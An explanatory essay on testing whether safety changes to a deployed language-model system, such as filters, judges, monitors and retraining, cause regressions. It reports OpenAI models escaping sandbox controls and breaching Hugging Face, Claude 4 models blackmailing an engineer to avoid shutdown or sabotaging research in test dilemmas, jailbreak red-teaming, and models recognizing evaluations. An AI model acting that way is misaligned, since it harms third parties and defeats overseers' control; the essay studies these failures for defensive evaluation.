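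The average per token can also hide a large shift at one important token. Suppose again that the chance of a dangerous number rises from 1% to 4% at one token in an answer about doses, and nothing else changes. The divergence at that token is about 0.017 nats. Averaged over 500 tokens, it is 0.00003 nats, far below the 0.001 that looked harmless, yet four times as many parents get the dangerous number. An owner who uses this method should check the largest divergences as well as the average.

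Stored answers contain only what the baseline wrote, so they probably don't include a harmful answer that the candidate sometimes gives but the baseline almost never does. The owner should also let the candidate write some answers and score them under both models. Owners of rented models may not be able to do any of this. Chauvin and colleagues found some services that supply probabilities, but only for the 5 to 20 most likely tokens, so a rare dangerous token might not appear.

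Comparing probabilities is a very good way to detect that something has changed. Chauvin and colleagues call two services equivalent only if their distributions of responses match for every prompt. They tested their method on 290 slightly altered versions of five models. It reliably detected the removal of about 0.1% of a model's weights, whereas comparing scores on 100 algebra questions detected the change only once about 6% had been removed. But a small, harmless edit to the instructions could also trigger a test this sensitive, and the test doesn't show whether the answers got worse.

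### Averages and slices

Average scores have the opposite weakness. Harmful requests are 0.1% of the health assistant's traffic. If the candidate answered all of them, its average score on typical traffic would fall by at most 0.1 percentage points. Slightly better answers to ordinary questions could easily outweigh that drop, and the owner would then see a higher average.

Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023), in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, found this kind of hidden damage in a case study of toxicity detection. They asked five models of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 family whether online comments were toxic, and treated each pair of models as a possible update. Overall, 10.9% of verdicts went from right to wrong. In 88% of cases where an update raised the average accuracy, at least one verdict still got worse. In 64% of these regressions, the model had given the same verdict on all 20 repeated runs,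 so most were not close calls.

One of the test sets had 174 discussions from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Toxic discussions made up 43% of the set but 90% of the regressions, so the updates mainly caused the models to miss toxic content. This is usually the worse kind of mistake for someone running a filter.

Ma and colleagues concluded that regression tests should score slices, which are groups of related cases, because single verdicts flip too often to serve as tests and an average over all cases is too coarse. A slice fails when its score drops by more than a threshold. Their slices relied on labels that other researchers had already attached to the discussions in their data, such as whether the toxicity concerned politics. Few system owners have such labels for their test questions.

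A later method, described by Muse, Briand and colleagues (2026) in *CASPER*, finds slices automatically. They demonstrated it on an AI agent that repairs faults in software, using 500 real faults as test cases. The method works in three steps:

- It reads the logs of the old version and computes ten measures of how the agent worked on each case, for example how much of its effort went into testing.
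- A search algorithm tries many ways of dividing the cases into slices. It favours slices whose cases have similar measures and nearly all succeeded or nearly all failed.
- After a change, the new version runs one to four cases from each slice, and the method ranks the slices by how likely they are to have got worse.

This ranking found the damaged slices sooner than a random order did, with scores 8% to 49% higher on the researchers' measure. It is useful when the owner can't afford to rerun everything. To check the rankings, the researchers also compared complete results for two changes of model and two changes of instructions:

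| Change | Faults repaired before | Faults repaired after | Slices that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model from another family | 56.4% | 63.4% | 13 of 52 |
| Model from the same family | 71.4% | 76.8% | 7 of 52 |
| First change of instructions | 56.4% | 50.6% | 28 of 52 |
| Second change of instructions | 37.8% | 62.4% | 12 of 60 |

In the last row, the overall success rate rose by almost 25 percentage points, yet a fifth of the slices got worse. Some of these declines may be due to chance, because the slices have only 5 to 19 cases each and a single extra failure makes a slice count as worse. The search also deliberately groups cases that all succeeded the first time, and such a slice can only stay the same or get worse. Running the old version twice would show how many slices appear to get worse when nothing has changed.

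The health assistant's owner could start with slices by topic, such as children's doses, pregnancy and combinations of drugs. Abbas and colleagues recommend also dividing test cases by how serious a mistake would be, because a tiny average loss can be harmful if it comes from rare, severe cases. But a slice's score is still an average. In a slice of 200 questions about children's doses, ten better answers about teenagers would cancel out ten worse ones about babies.

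### Who judges the answers

Most of these comparisons depend on labels that record whether an answer is a refusal, contains an error or could cause harm. A fixed rule is the quickest way to assign them, and it always gives the same answer the same label. But a rule that looks for the words "I can't help with that" will count an answer as a refusal even if it goes on to explain how to make a poison. A person would notice, but reading 10,000 answers at two minutes each takes more than 300 hours, so many testers use another language model to assign the labels.

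A judge's mistakes distort the measured rates in a predictable way. Let θ be the true share of harmful answers, s the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, and f the share of harmless answers that it wrongly labels as harmful. The share of answers that the judge labels harmful is then

r = θs + (1 − θ)f

When harm is rare, the second term dominates. Suppose the judge catches 90% of harmful answers, and the candidate cuts the true share of harmful answers by half:

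| System | Truly harmful | Judge's false-alarm rate | Labelled harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.10% | 1% | 1.09% |
| Candidate | 0.05% | 1% | 1.04% |
| Candidate, if its style confuses the judge | 0.05% | 2% | 2.04% |

In the second row, a large improvement is barely visible. In the third, the judge makes slightly more mistakes on the candidate's answers than on the baseline's, so the candidate appears almost twice as harmful even though it is safer.

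Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such a reversal with real models. Two judge models marked Gemma 3's and Qwen 2.5's answers to biology questions. Gemma was right 4.8 percentage points more often, but the judges' raw marks put it about 12 points behind, because both judges were much worse at marking its answers than Qwen's.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains the usual correction. People label a sample of answers, and the tester compares their labels with the judge's to estimate s and f, then solves for the true share, θ = (r − f)/(s − f). But Fiedler shows that this can make a comparison worse if the tester uses the same s and f for both systems. In the biology test, correcting this way put Gemma 22 points behind with one judge and 33 with the other. Another correction, which used separate human labels for each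 model, got the direction right but overstated Gemma's lead at 13 to 15 points. The owner of the health assistant should therefore have people label answers from both the baseline and the candidate.

A baseline and candidate built on the same model are probably more alike than Gemma and Qwen, which come from different companies. But even a difference in style can affect a judge's accuracy. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found in *Know Thy Judge* that changes to features such as output style raised a safety judge's miss rate by up to 24 percentage points on the same dataset. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that judges checked on one model's outputs do worse on outputs from other models and defences. An instruction that makes the health assistant sound more cautious could therefore lower the measured rate of harm without making the advice any safer.

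Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, compared six LLM judges and found them less reliable at assessing professional advice in regulated fields, such as finance, than at assessing violence. Claude Haiku 4.5 stood out by labelling most of the advice unsafe, on the grounds that a language model should not give it.

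High agreement can also be misleading. Another judge, Command-A, gave the same safety verdict on translated versions of an answer 98.7% of the time, but mainly because it gave nearly every answer the same verdict. It scored only 0.09 on a scale that corrects for this, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Giving the judge more detailed instructions may not solve the problem. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 judges and found that the judges rarely changed their verdicts when given a definition of safety that differed from the one they had learned. If the owner permits advice on doses but the judge keeps labelling it unsafe, the owner may need a different judge, or people, to assess those answers.

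## Safety measures added around the model

Filters, fallbacks, permission limits and monitors act on what goes into a model or what comes out of it. Adding one does not change the model's weights or instructions, so the model writes the same range of answers as before. This makes them much easier to check than a new instruction or retraining, either of which can reword every answer.

### How much a filter can change

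Suppose the owner of the health assistant adds an output filter that replaces flagged answers and passes on all the others untouched. For one particular request, let φ be the probability that the filter flags the answer. Let A be any property that an answer can have, such as a wrong dose, and let Q(A) be the probability that a replacement has it. The filter would flag some of the baseline's answers with property A and pass the rest:

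P_B(A) = P_B(A, passed) + P_B(A, flagged)

The candidate keeps the answers that pass and substitutes a replacement for the others:

P_C(A) = P_B(A, passed) + φ Q(A)

Subtracting the baseline from the candidate leaves

P_C(A) − P_B(A) = φ Q(A) − P_B(A, flagged)

Both terms on the right lie between 0 and φ, so

|P_C(A) − P_B(A)| ≤ φ

If the filter flags one in 1,000 answers to the question about paracetamol, the frequency of any property of those answers can change by at most 0.1 percentage points. The owner does not have to list the properties in advance, and having to do so is the main difficulty in showing that nothing else changed. By comparison, a divergence of 0.001 nats per token between two models still allowed a change of 50 percentage points over a 500-token answer.

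The inequality also holds for all traffic combined, with φ as the overall flag rate. For harmful requests φ is close to 1, so the inequality allows the large change that the owner wants. A deterministic input filter is simpler still, because each request is either blocked before it reaches the model or gets exactly the same range of answers as before.

The bound limits how many answers change, but it doesn't measure how much each change matters. One of the blocked questions might come from a parent whose child has just swallowed a bottle of tablets. If the replacement is a fixed refusal with no harmful content, Q(harmful) is 0 and harmful answers can only become rarer. If a fallback model writes the replacement, it may give harmful advice where the original model would have refused.

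### Why most flags are wrong

Assume that the new filter catches 95% of harmful messages and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones. In a month of 1,000,000 messages it would do the following:

| Messages | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 4,995 | 994,005 | 999,000 |
| All | 5,945 | 994,055 | 1,000,000 |

The filter flags 0.59% of messages, and only 950 of its 5,945 flags (16%) are correct. It is fairly accurate, but its false alarms outnumber its correct flags because, as with the judge models, almost all the messages are harmless. Catching every harmful message would raise the share of correct flags only to 17%, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to 49%.

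Users notice how often false alarms occur per conversation. If each conversation has ten messages, the filter affects at most ten times 0.59%, or 5.9%, of conversations. The figure is 5.8% if flags occur independently and lower if they cluster, as when a nurse asks several questions about overdoses in a row.

### Testing on stored answers

The owner can run a first filter over last month's log, as when comparing two filters on stored messages. The flagged questions and answers are a complete list of what the filter would have changed at first, and the model doesn't have to produce any new output. If flagged requests go to a fallback model, that model has to write 5,945 new answers, still far fewer than a million.

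A classifier usually gives each message a score, so running it once over the log also shows the flag rate at every possible threshold. The owner can then choose a threshold before turning the filter on for users.

People have to judge whether each flag is right. At 30 seconds each, reading all 5,945 flagged messages takes about 50 hours. The harmful messages the filter missed are much harder to find, because there are only 50 among the 994,055 that passed, or about one in 20,000. A random sample of 2,000 passed messages would contain no harmful ones about 90% of the time, and the owner could easily conclude that the filter misses nothing.

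Testers therefore usually measure misses on a separate collection of harmful examples. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, used about 7,000 stored exchanges in which hired testers had tried to get information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They included only testers whose work had never been used to train the classifiers. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded against the best version of one detector. This rate is useful for comparing filters on the same attacks, but real attackers may not behave like hired testers, and the collection contains no attacks invented later.

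### What changes after the first block

The calculation from the log is exact only up to the first flag in each conversation. If the filter blocked the assistant's third answer, for example, the parent would never see it. The parent's next message in the log replies to that answer, so the rest of the log records a conversation that would not have taken place.

Users also adapt. A parent may reword the question, ask a different assistant or give up, and someone looking for a poison will probably try other wordings until one works. Cunningham and colleagues write that adversaries typically develop new attacks against defences that used to work. Their testers had found two classes of attack that got past the previous generation of classifiers. The miss rate some months after release is therefore likely to be higher than the one measured before release.

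The bound also doesn't account for delay. A filter that waits for the complete answer slows every reply, including the 99.4% that it passes, and some parents will send the question again or close the app. Cunningham and colleagues reduce the delay by checking the answer in small batches of tokens while the model is still writing, but a user may then read the beginning of an answer before the filter stops it.

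### Claude Fable 5, June to November 2026

Anthropic changed the filters around Fable 5 and its successors several times in five months and published figures for most of the changes. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced the launch on 9 June. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safety measures. Fable is for general use, and Mythos is for a small group of approved organisations. Fable's classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training a competing model on Claude's answers). Flagged requests went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user saw a notice.

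In early data, fewer than 5% of sessions involved a fallback. The Hacker News (2026) points out that this figure includes correct blocks, so it is an upper limit on the disruption from false alarms. The rate per message could be much lower. If sessions averaged ten messages, flagging about 0.5% of messages would affect about 5% of sessions.

In an internal Anthropic test where nobody tried to evade the safeguards, the classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on hacking tasks. An outside partner sent single harmful requests about cyberattacks, some combined with one of 30 publicly known jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards), and Fable 5 complied with none. Testers who were offered rewards spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across a wide range of requests, though the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards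 one. These results are good evidence that simple misuse would fail, but they do not measure what share of harmful requests gets through in actual use.

Anthropic also began keeping all traffic with these models for 30 days, partly to find false alarms. This gives the company the stored text it needs to compare filters exactly.

One safety measure at launch weakened the system's answers to requests that seemed to be about developing advanced language models, without telling the user. thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, quotes the methods from the system card, Anthropic's safety document for the model: changes to the prompt, steering vectors (numbers added to a model's internal calculations to push its answers in a chosen direction) and a light form of retraining. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

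After an outcry, Anthropic apologised and said on 10 June that it would make the measure visible, as Goldman reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (2026). The changelog of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 records the revision on 11 June, and these requests now go to an Opus model like the others. The company warned that users might see more false alarms as it refined the classifiers, but did not say how many.

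If the hidden measure acted only on flagged requests, it too could change at most about 0.03% of answers, but nobody outside Anthropic could have found out which ones. Testers can exclude answers that carry a fallback notice, but secretly weakened answers would have stayed in the results and lowered the model's score.

Fable 5 was offline from 12 June, when the US government placed export controls on it, until 1 July. On 30 June, Anthropic announced a new cybersecurity classifier and gave one measurement of it, that it blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. A classifier trained to stop one technique should do well against it, so this figure is a poor guide to how often it misses other attacks. Government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong, but the announcement includes no score from them. It also gives no figure for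 how many more harmless coding requests the classifier flags.

Those false alarms are partly deliberate. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, as a "safety margin" around the dangerous ones, and it made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. A wider margin should let fewer dangerous requests through, but outsiders can't judge whether that was worth the extra false alarms without knowing both error rates. The gain may have been small in this case, since Anthropic's tests found that several weaker models could already do what the technique got Fable 5 to do.

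For the narrower biology filter of 7 August, Anthropic used expert advice to rewrite the classifier's "constitution", the written rules on which content to block. It then produced new training data from those rules and retrained the classifier. By then, Opus 5 had replaced Opus 4.8 as the fallback for biology, so a newer model answered the questions that the filter still flagged.

The 85% reduction in the August tests covers all biology fallbacks, including correct ones. Fallbacks could drop that much without more dangerous content getting through only if at least 85% of the earlier ones were unnecessary. That is plausible, because Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked. The health assistant's filter could not make the same reduction safely. Cutting its 5,945 flags by 85% would leave 892, fewer than the 950 harmful messages it now catches, so it would miss at least 58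 of them.

Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard’* reports a 60% reduction in false alarms from the cybersecurity filter. Part of the reduction came from a policy change that allowed Fable to look for software vulnerabilities, though not to write programs that exploit them. A request that was correctly blocked under the old policy can count as harmless under the new one, so the 60% reflects both a more accurate classifier and a more permissive rule. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 adds that the safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5.

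The release also showed how much the filters reduced performance on ordinary work, because Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which share the same weights, on the same tasks. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) collects the results. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 technical tasks in fields such as physics simulation and computer-aided design, Mythos scored 60.9% and Fable 55.8%. With a standard error of about two points on each score, chance would produce a gap this large roughly one time in fourteen. Stronger evidence comes from Anthropic, which attributes the gap to tasks on which an earlier, less precise version of the cybersecurity filter intervened. According to paddo, none of the 66 tasks was about hacking.

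Other tests of Fable 5.1 show the risk of using another model as the replacement. Testers hid hostile instructions in the material that AI agents were working on. Against one strong simulated attacker, the system sent 64% of requests to a fallback model, and all the successful attacks came from fallback answers rather than the 2,826 that Fable 5.1 wrote itself. This may somewhat overstate Fable's advantage, because the classifier had already diverted the requests that looked most suspicious. Still, Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 with its fallbacks was slightly less aligned than Mythos 5.1 alone, because the fallback models answered some requests that Mythos would have refused.

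Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the latest versions on 9 November. In early testing across three products, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Blocks fell by about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology. If these were the only two categories, about three-quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks were in cybersecurity.

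These reductions can't be multiplied with the ones for Fable 5.1, because the September figure is for false alarms and the November figure is for all blocks. Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones, but Help Net Security reports no miss rate. From June to November, the company gave percentages for how much less its filters interfere but mostly described in words how much they still catch, partly because misses are harder to count in a log than flags.

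### What constitutional classifiers cost

Anthropic has published more about the research behind its filters, which it calls constitutional classifiers because it generates their training examples from a written constitution. The newest version that it has described in detail is the one in Cunningham and colleagues' paper of January 2026. It works in two stages:

- A probe checks every exchange. It is a simple formula applied to numbers that the main model computes anyway, so it costs almost nothing and doesn't alter the answer.
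- If the probe's score is above a threshold, a separate classifier examines the question and answer together. The final score is 55% the probe's and 45% the classifier's.

Cunningham and colleagues ran this system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic for a month in shadow mode, in which it recorded its decisions without acting on them. The probe passed about 5.5% of the traffic to the classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% of all traffic. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system adds roughly 1% to the computing required.

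The paper compares this version with three earlier designs. The computing costs are relative to the previous generation, and the weaknesses are attacks that obtained detailed answers to more than five of the eight forbidden questions that the testers had to ask:

| System | Computing cost | Serious weaknesses found | Real traffic flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production version | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 attempts | 0.050% |
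| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 attempts | 0.036% |
| One classifier for question and answer together | 150% | 2 in 226,000 attempts | 0.038% |
| Previous generation | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |

The reduction in computation is large and easy to verify. The gain in robustness is less certain because the counts of weaknesses found are small. If the production version were no better than the two classifiers in sequence, testers making 198,000 attempts would still find at most one weakness nearly half the time. The production version flags somewhat more traffic than the two designs just before it.

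How much the flag rate improved depends on the baseline. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that the first generation raised refusals by 0.38%, and Anthropic's later summary describes the new rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop. Measured against the older system's 0.073% in the table, the drop is about 32%. Differences in traffic, thresholds or training could explain why the older system's rate was so much lower the second time. The summary also calls the 0.05% a refusal rate on harmless queries, but the paper defines it as the share of all queries that the system would refuse, which includes any correct flags.

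The first generation cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% but increased compute use by 23.7%. An earlier prototype had refused too many harmless requests.

The health assistant's owner should not expect a flag rate of 0.05% from a filter for harmful medical requests. Anthropic's classifiers in these studies screen for help with weapons of mass destruction, which probably makes up much less than 0.1% of traffic. At a 0.05% flag rate, the health assistant's filter would flag only 500 messages a month and miss at least half of the 1,000 harmful ones.

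The same threshold also flags different shares of different collections of text. Cunningham and colleagues set the previous generation and the single classifier to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On Anthropic's traffic, the same thresholds flagged 0.073% and 0.038%, respectively.

### Limits on actions and wider monitoring at OpenAI

Permission limits restrict what a model can do, whatever it writes. OpenAI tightened its limits after a July 2026 incident described in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026). During internal tests of hacking ability, its models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models had fewer safeguards during the tests than OpenAI's public products have.

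OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) lists the measures the company added by mid-August. Code written by a model must run in a more strongly isolated sandbox, a virtual computer with restricted access to everything outside it. New network controls are meant to prevent a breach of one component from being enough to give access to the internet. OpenAI also removed shared services that might be vulnerable and reduced standing privileges, the access rights a program holds all the time. These measures do not change a model's weights, although OpenAI separately increased its alignment training.

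Such limits are ordinary program code, so exact tests work on them. The bound from the start of this section also applies, with φ as the probability that a run meets a limit. The bound is very useful for a short conversation about paracetamol, because the assistant never tries to order anything. But an agent that works for hours may meet some limit in almost every run and then try another route, in which case the bound allows almost any change.

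A sandbox can also fail after passing its tests. OpenAI had tested and validated the earlier one, but the models combined several flaws nobody had known about. Testing each rule separately shows that it works against the attempts the testers made, but a capable model may make others.

OpenAI's monitoring already covered many training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not the tests in which the incident happened. The company now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) and all tests that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For its more powerful Astra models, it also requires monitoring whenever they are used with tools.

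OpenAI's new monitoring works in stages, like Anthropic's filters. Detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to more expensive automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and its whole sequence of actions. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

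A monitor of this kind doesn't change the model's output until somebody acts on an alert, so adding it can't directly spoil a harmless answer. But harmful activity may continue for up to an hour after the system first detects it. The monitoring also uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors, compared with roughly 1% for Anthropic's classifiers, which have the easier task of classifying single exchanges.

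OpenAI tested its current monitors on the stored records of the incident and found that they would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. Like testing a filter on old messages, this needs no new output from the model, and the result is exact up to the first alert. How staff would have responded is unknown. The test probably also makes the monitors look better than they are, because OpenAI had used what it learned from the investigation to improve its monitoring of these types of behaviour.

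Other evidence is harder to attribute to a single measure. In a test that OpenAI built after the incident, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases when they ran with ChatGPT's usual software and system prompt. The test added both at once, and the prompt affects the model's own choices, so the drop is hard to attribute to the software alone. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar case, in which the company paused internal access to another model after new kinds of failure. Before restoring limited access, it improved the model's alignment, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions and gave users more control.

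OpenAI's August posts also give no false-alarm rate for the monitors. A monitor that sent an alert every hour would have caught the July incident too, but staff would soon have started ignoring it.

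## Safety measures that change the model's own answers

The health assistant's owner planned to follow the output filter with a line about poisons in the instructions and then a round of safety retraining. Both change what the model writes, so they can prevent a harmful answer instead of catching it afterwards. An owner with access to the model's weights can also try unlearning, which aims to remove a body of knowledge; editing, which replaces single facts; or steering, which pushes the model's internal calculations in a chosen direction.

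Instructions, retraining, model edits and steering vectors affect how the model produces every answer, whereas a filter leaves the answers it doesn't flag unchanged.

### How each measure changes the probabilities

A **new instruction** affects every answer, because the model attends to it as well as to the question when generating each token. It usually shifts the probabilities only slightly where it is irrelevant, because models learn in training to apply an instruction mainly where it fits. But an instruction that Anthropic added to Claude Code, its programming assistant, lowered the assistant's coding scores.

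**Safety retraining** changes the weights. In its simplest form, the owner supplies a request x′ with a good answer y′, and the software moves each weight slightly in the direction that makes y′ more probable:

w_new = w + η ∇log p(y′|x′)

Here w is the list of all the weights, η is a small step size, and the gradient ∇ lists how strongly the log probability responds to each weight. The same step also changes the log probability of any other answer y to any other request x, by approximately

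Δ log p(y|x) ≈ η ∇log p(y|x) · ∇log p(y′|x′)

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. The result is zero only if the two answers depend on entirely different weights, or if the positive and negative products happen to cancel. If these changes add up to 0.1 over a round of training for a dangerous number in an answer about doses, that number's probability rises from 1% to about 1.1%, even though no training example mentioned doses.

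**Unlearning** usually means retraining the model to write something blank, generic or different where it used to reproduce the unwanted knowledge. Information about poisons shares weights with information about medicines, so weakening one can weaken the other. After unlearning the lethal dose of paracetamol, a health assistant may also fail to recognise an overdose.

**Editing** aims for a much smaller change. Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), a common method, treats one table of weights W as a memory that turns the model's internal description of a subject, k, into facts about it. The method adds a correction built from two lists of numbers, v and u:

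W_new = W + u vᵀ

For a subject k, the table's output then changes by (v · k) u. The list u carries the new fact, and v determines how strongly it applies to each subject. If v · k is 1 for the edited subject and 0.02 for another, the other subject receives 2% of the correction. The output stays the same only for subjects where v · k is exactly 0.

**Steering** leaves both the weights and the text alone. At each token, the software adds a fixed list of numbers v, multiplied by a strength α, to the model's internal state h:

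h_new = h + αv

Engineers often find v by recording the model's internal state on two contrasting sets of texts, such as refusals and helpful answers, and subtracting one average from the other. The difference may include traits they didn't want. For example, if the refusals were also more hesitant than the helpful answers, v may make the answer to the parent's question about paracetamol more hesitant too.

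### Reach, reversal and the cost of testing

| Measure | What it alters | How to undo it | What to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| New instruction | The text before every message | Restore the old wording | New answers on every topic |
| Safety retraining | Potentially all the weights | Load the old weights | New answers on every topic, for each retrained version |
| Unlearning | Potentially all the weights | Load the old weights, which still contain the knowledge | The same, plus neighbouring subjects and attempts to recover the knowledge |
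| Editing | Usually a few tables of weights | Subtract the correction or load the old weights | The same, plus rewordings and related facts |
| Steering | The internal state at every token | Set the strength to 0 | New answers on every topic, at each strength |

An instruction is the easiest of these measures to write and remove, but not the easiest to test. Each new wording requires the model to answer the test questions again, unlike a new threshold for a filter, and someone has to judge each new set of answers.

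The bound for filters doesn't help here, because every answer passes through the altered system and φ is 1. The owner can make the bound useful again by making the measure conditional. If an input classifier selects which messages get the line about poisons, all the others reach the model exactly as before. Anthropic's hidden measure in Fable 5 worked roughly like this. However, a conditional measure isn't applied to harmful requests that the classifier misses. If the classifier were as accurate as the filter in the earlier example, 50 harmful requests a month would reach the model without the extra line. Conditional retraining also requires keeping two models in service.

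### Whether the intended change carries over

A safety measure that changes a model's answers can change them too little as well as too much. The model may learn to refuse the requests in its training examples but still answer harmful requests that look different.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues studied this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), after finding that Claude 4 models sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas. In one, the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. In others, it could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did the wrong thing in 22% of these tests on average.

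The researchers first generated tens of thousands of similar dilemmas and trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant behaved well. The rate fell only to 15%. They then produced new transcripts by giving the assistant extra instructions about values such as honesty and deference to human decisions, and deleted those instructions before training. The resulting answers were more likely to explain why the assistant refused to misbehave. Training on the best set of these transcripts lowered the rate to about 3%, and using nearly three times as much data lowered it to about 1%.

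Both kinds of transcript showed the same good behaviour, so the explanations probably account for most of the difference. Repeating some of the measurements with 8,000 transcripts in every set gave similar results, which rules out the amount of data as the main cause.

These results still came from tests that closely resembled the training. On separate automated audits, training on similar dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of only two released models that Anthropic trained this way, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than the later Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes the test less likely to detect a remaining problem.

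In a different dataset, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice, so the assistant has nothing to gain and no action to take. With 3 million tokens of these conversations, the model did as well on the original tests as with 85 million tokens of imitation dilemmas, and it did better on the audits. This result depended on the quality of the advice. As the last step in making the dataset, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without that step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%, hardly better than before this training.

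Other training material that did not resemble the tests also helped. Training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut one model's blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In experiments with a smaller model, the improvement lasted through a later round of reinforcement learning. Adding unused tools and more varied system prompts to ordinary safety training gave a smaller improvement.

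For the health assistant, this suggests including the reasons in any examples of refusals and keeping a set of harmful requests that the training data never imitates. Training directly on the problem can still be right for a narrow fault, such as a specific jailbreak, where Kutasov and colleagues consider it sensible.

In one of these experiments, a test about sabotaging cancer research, Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Companies that build on another provider's model routinely give the assistant their own name for it in the system prompt, and doing so may weaken the effect of the provider's safety training.

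Seven months later, a summary from the same company was less encouraging. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Both accounts can be true, because Kutasov and colleagues worked mostly with Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 and found their best dataset after trying many variants, several of which barely worked. They also say they don't fully understand why some of their methods succeed. Retraining may therefore carry over to new situations, but an owner has to measure this each time.

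Evidence from one model may not hold for the next. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about their intended behaviour before the usual alignment training. Two models given identical alignment training could end up with different values, depending on which documents they had seen earlier. If a provider replaces the underlying model and the owner repeats the same retraining on the new one, the owner should also repeat the tests. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a way to measure which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more common, which might eventually make such effects easier to predict.

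A model can also score well because it recognizes that it is being tested. Anthropic's interpretability team checked for this in Sonnet 4.5 by using steering to subtract a direction associated with awareness of being tested. One misalignment score rose from 0% to 8%. Because steering affects every answer, some of that increase may come from the steering itself rather than from reduced awareness of the test.

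The bias can also make a model look worse than it is. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study in which models that often reasoned about the evaluation obeyed warnings less often in tests than in comparable real use. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use. Such tests are therefore fairly useful for a retrofit, where the owner mainly needs to know whether the candidate is better than the baseline, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often either will misbehave with real users.

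### Searching for side effects that nobody listed

To find side effects outside any list of requirements, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, let language models propose differences between two systems and then test each proposal statistically. For the health assistant, their procedure would work as follows:

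1. Software groups test questions by topic, such as children's doses or pregnancy.
2. The baseline and the candidate both answer every question, with the same sampling settings.
3. A strong model reads about 20 answers from each system on one topic and describes a difference in words, for example "the candidate recommends a doctor more often and gives fewer exact doses".
4. A cheaper model receives this description and a single new answer, without being told which system wrote it. It gives a score from 0 to 100 for how well the answer fits the baseline's side of the description.
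5. A statistical test checks whether the scores separate the two systems better than chance.

The answers in step 4 come from questions that the proposing model has not seen, so a description that fits only a few odd examples should fail. The measure of success is the AUC, the probability that a random baseline answer gets a higher score than a random candidate answer. The AUC is 0.5 for a useless description and 1 for a perfect one.

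With many topics, some useless descriptions will pass by luck. At the usual 5% level, about seven out of 135 would. Pope and colleagues therefore use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. They sort the M descriptions by p-value, the probability of a result at least as good if the description were useless, and find the largest i for which

p_(i) ≤ (i/M) × 0.05

They accept that description and all those with smaller p-values. With 135 descriptions, if only one succeeded, its p-value would have to be below 0.0004, but the threshold becomes less strict as more succeed. They aim for no more than about 5% of the accepted descriptions to be false on average.

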